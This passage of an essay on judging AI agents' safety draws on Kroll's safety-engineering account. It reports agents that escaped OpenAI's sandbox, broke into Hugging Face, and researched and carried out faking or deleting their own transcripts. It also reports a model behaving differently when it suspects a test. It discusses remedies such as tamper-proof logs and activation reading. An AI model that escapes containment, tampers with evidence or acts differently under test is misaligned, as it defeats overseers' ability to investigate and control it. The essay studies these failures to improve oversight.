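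Kroll's account of safety engineering offers a better standard for developers. The designers of aircraft and medical devices start with properties that must always hold. For example, when a pilot moves a control, part of the wing or tail must respond, so the designers might fit several motors in case one fails. A developer can similarly require that an agent never reach a computer outside its test network, without listing the agent's uses. OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to ensure this in July 2026, and investigators could ask why it failed without knowing what the agents' weights meant.

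Kroll's argument still works for assigning responsibility. It works less well for judging whether an agent is safe, because his other method, observing inputs, outputs and outcomes, assumes that the system does not interfere with the evidence. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts that the agents themselves had written. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete those transcripts. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful fakes, all on a small scale, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

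Henry also notes that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's describes anyone reading the main model's activations, and that the investigators could not question that model afterwards. Tools for reading activations might not have helped much, since the Google DeepMind team thinks most existing techniques struggle with agents on long tasks. But developers can store logs where agents cannot change them, and keep a working copy of the model for investigators. OpenAI said that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff can explain why that monitoring was not running in July, since that depended on people's decisions.

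Better records cannot show whether an agent behaved well because it had recognised a test. The hiring network scores a CV the same way whether an applicant or an auditor submits it, but an agent may act differently for an auditor. Claude Opus 4.6's output did not always show when the model took itself to be under test. An examiner may therefore have to look at the agent's activations, which researchers can so far read only in part.
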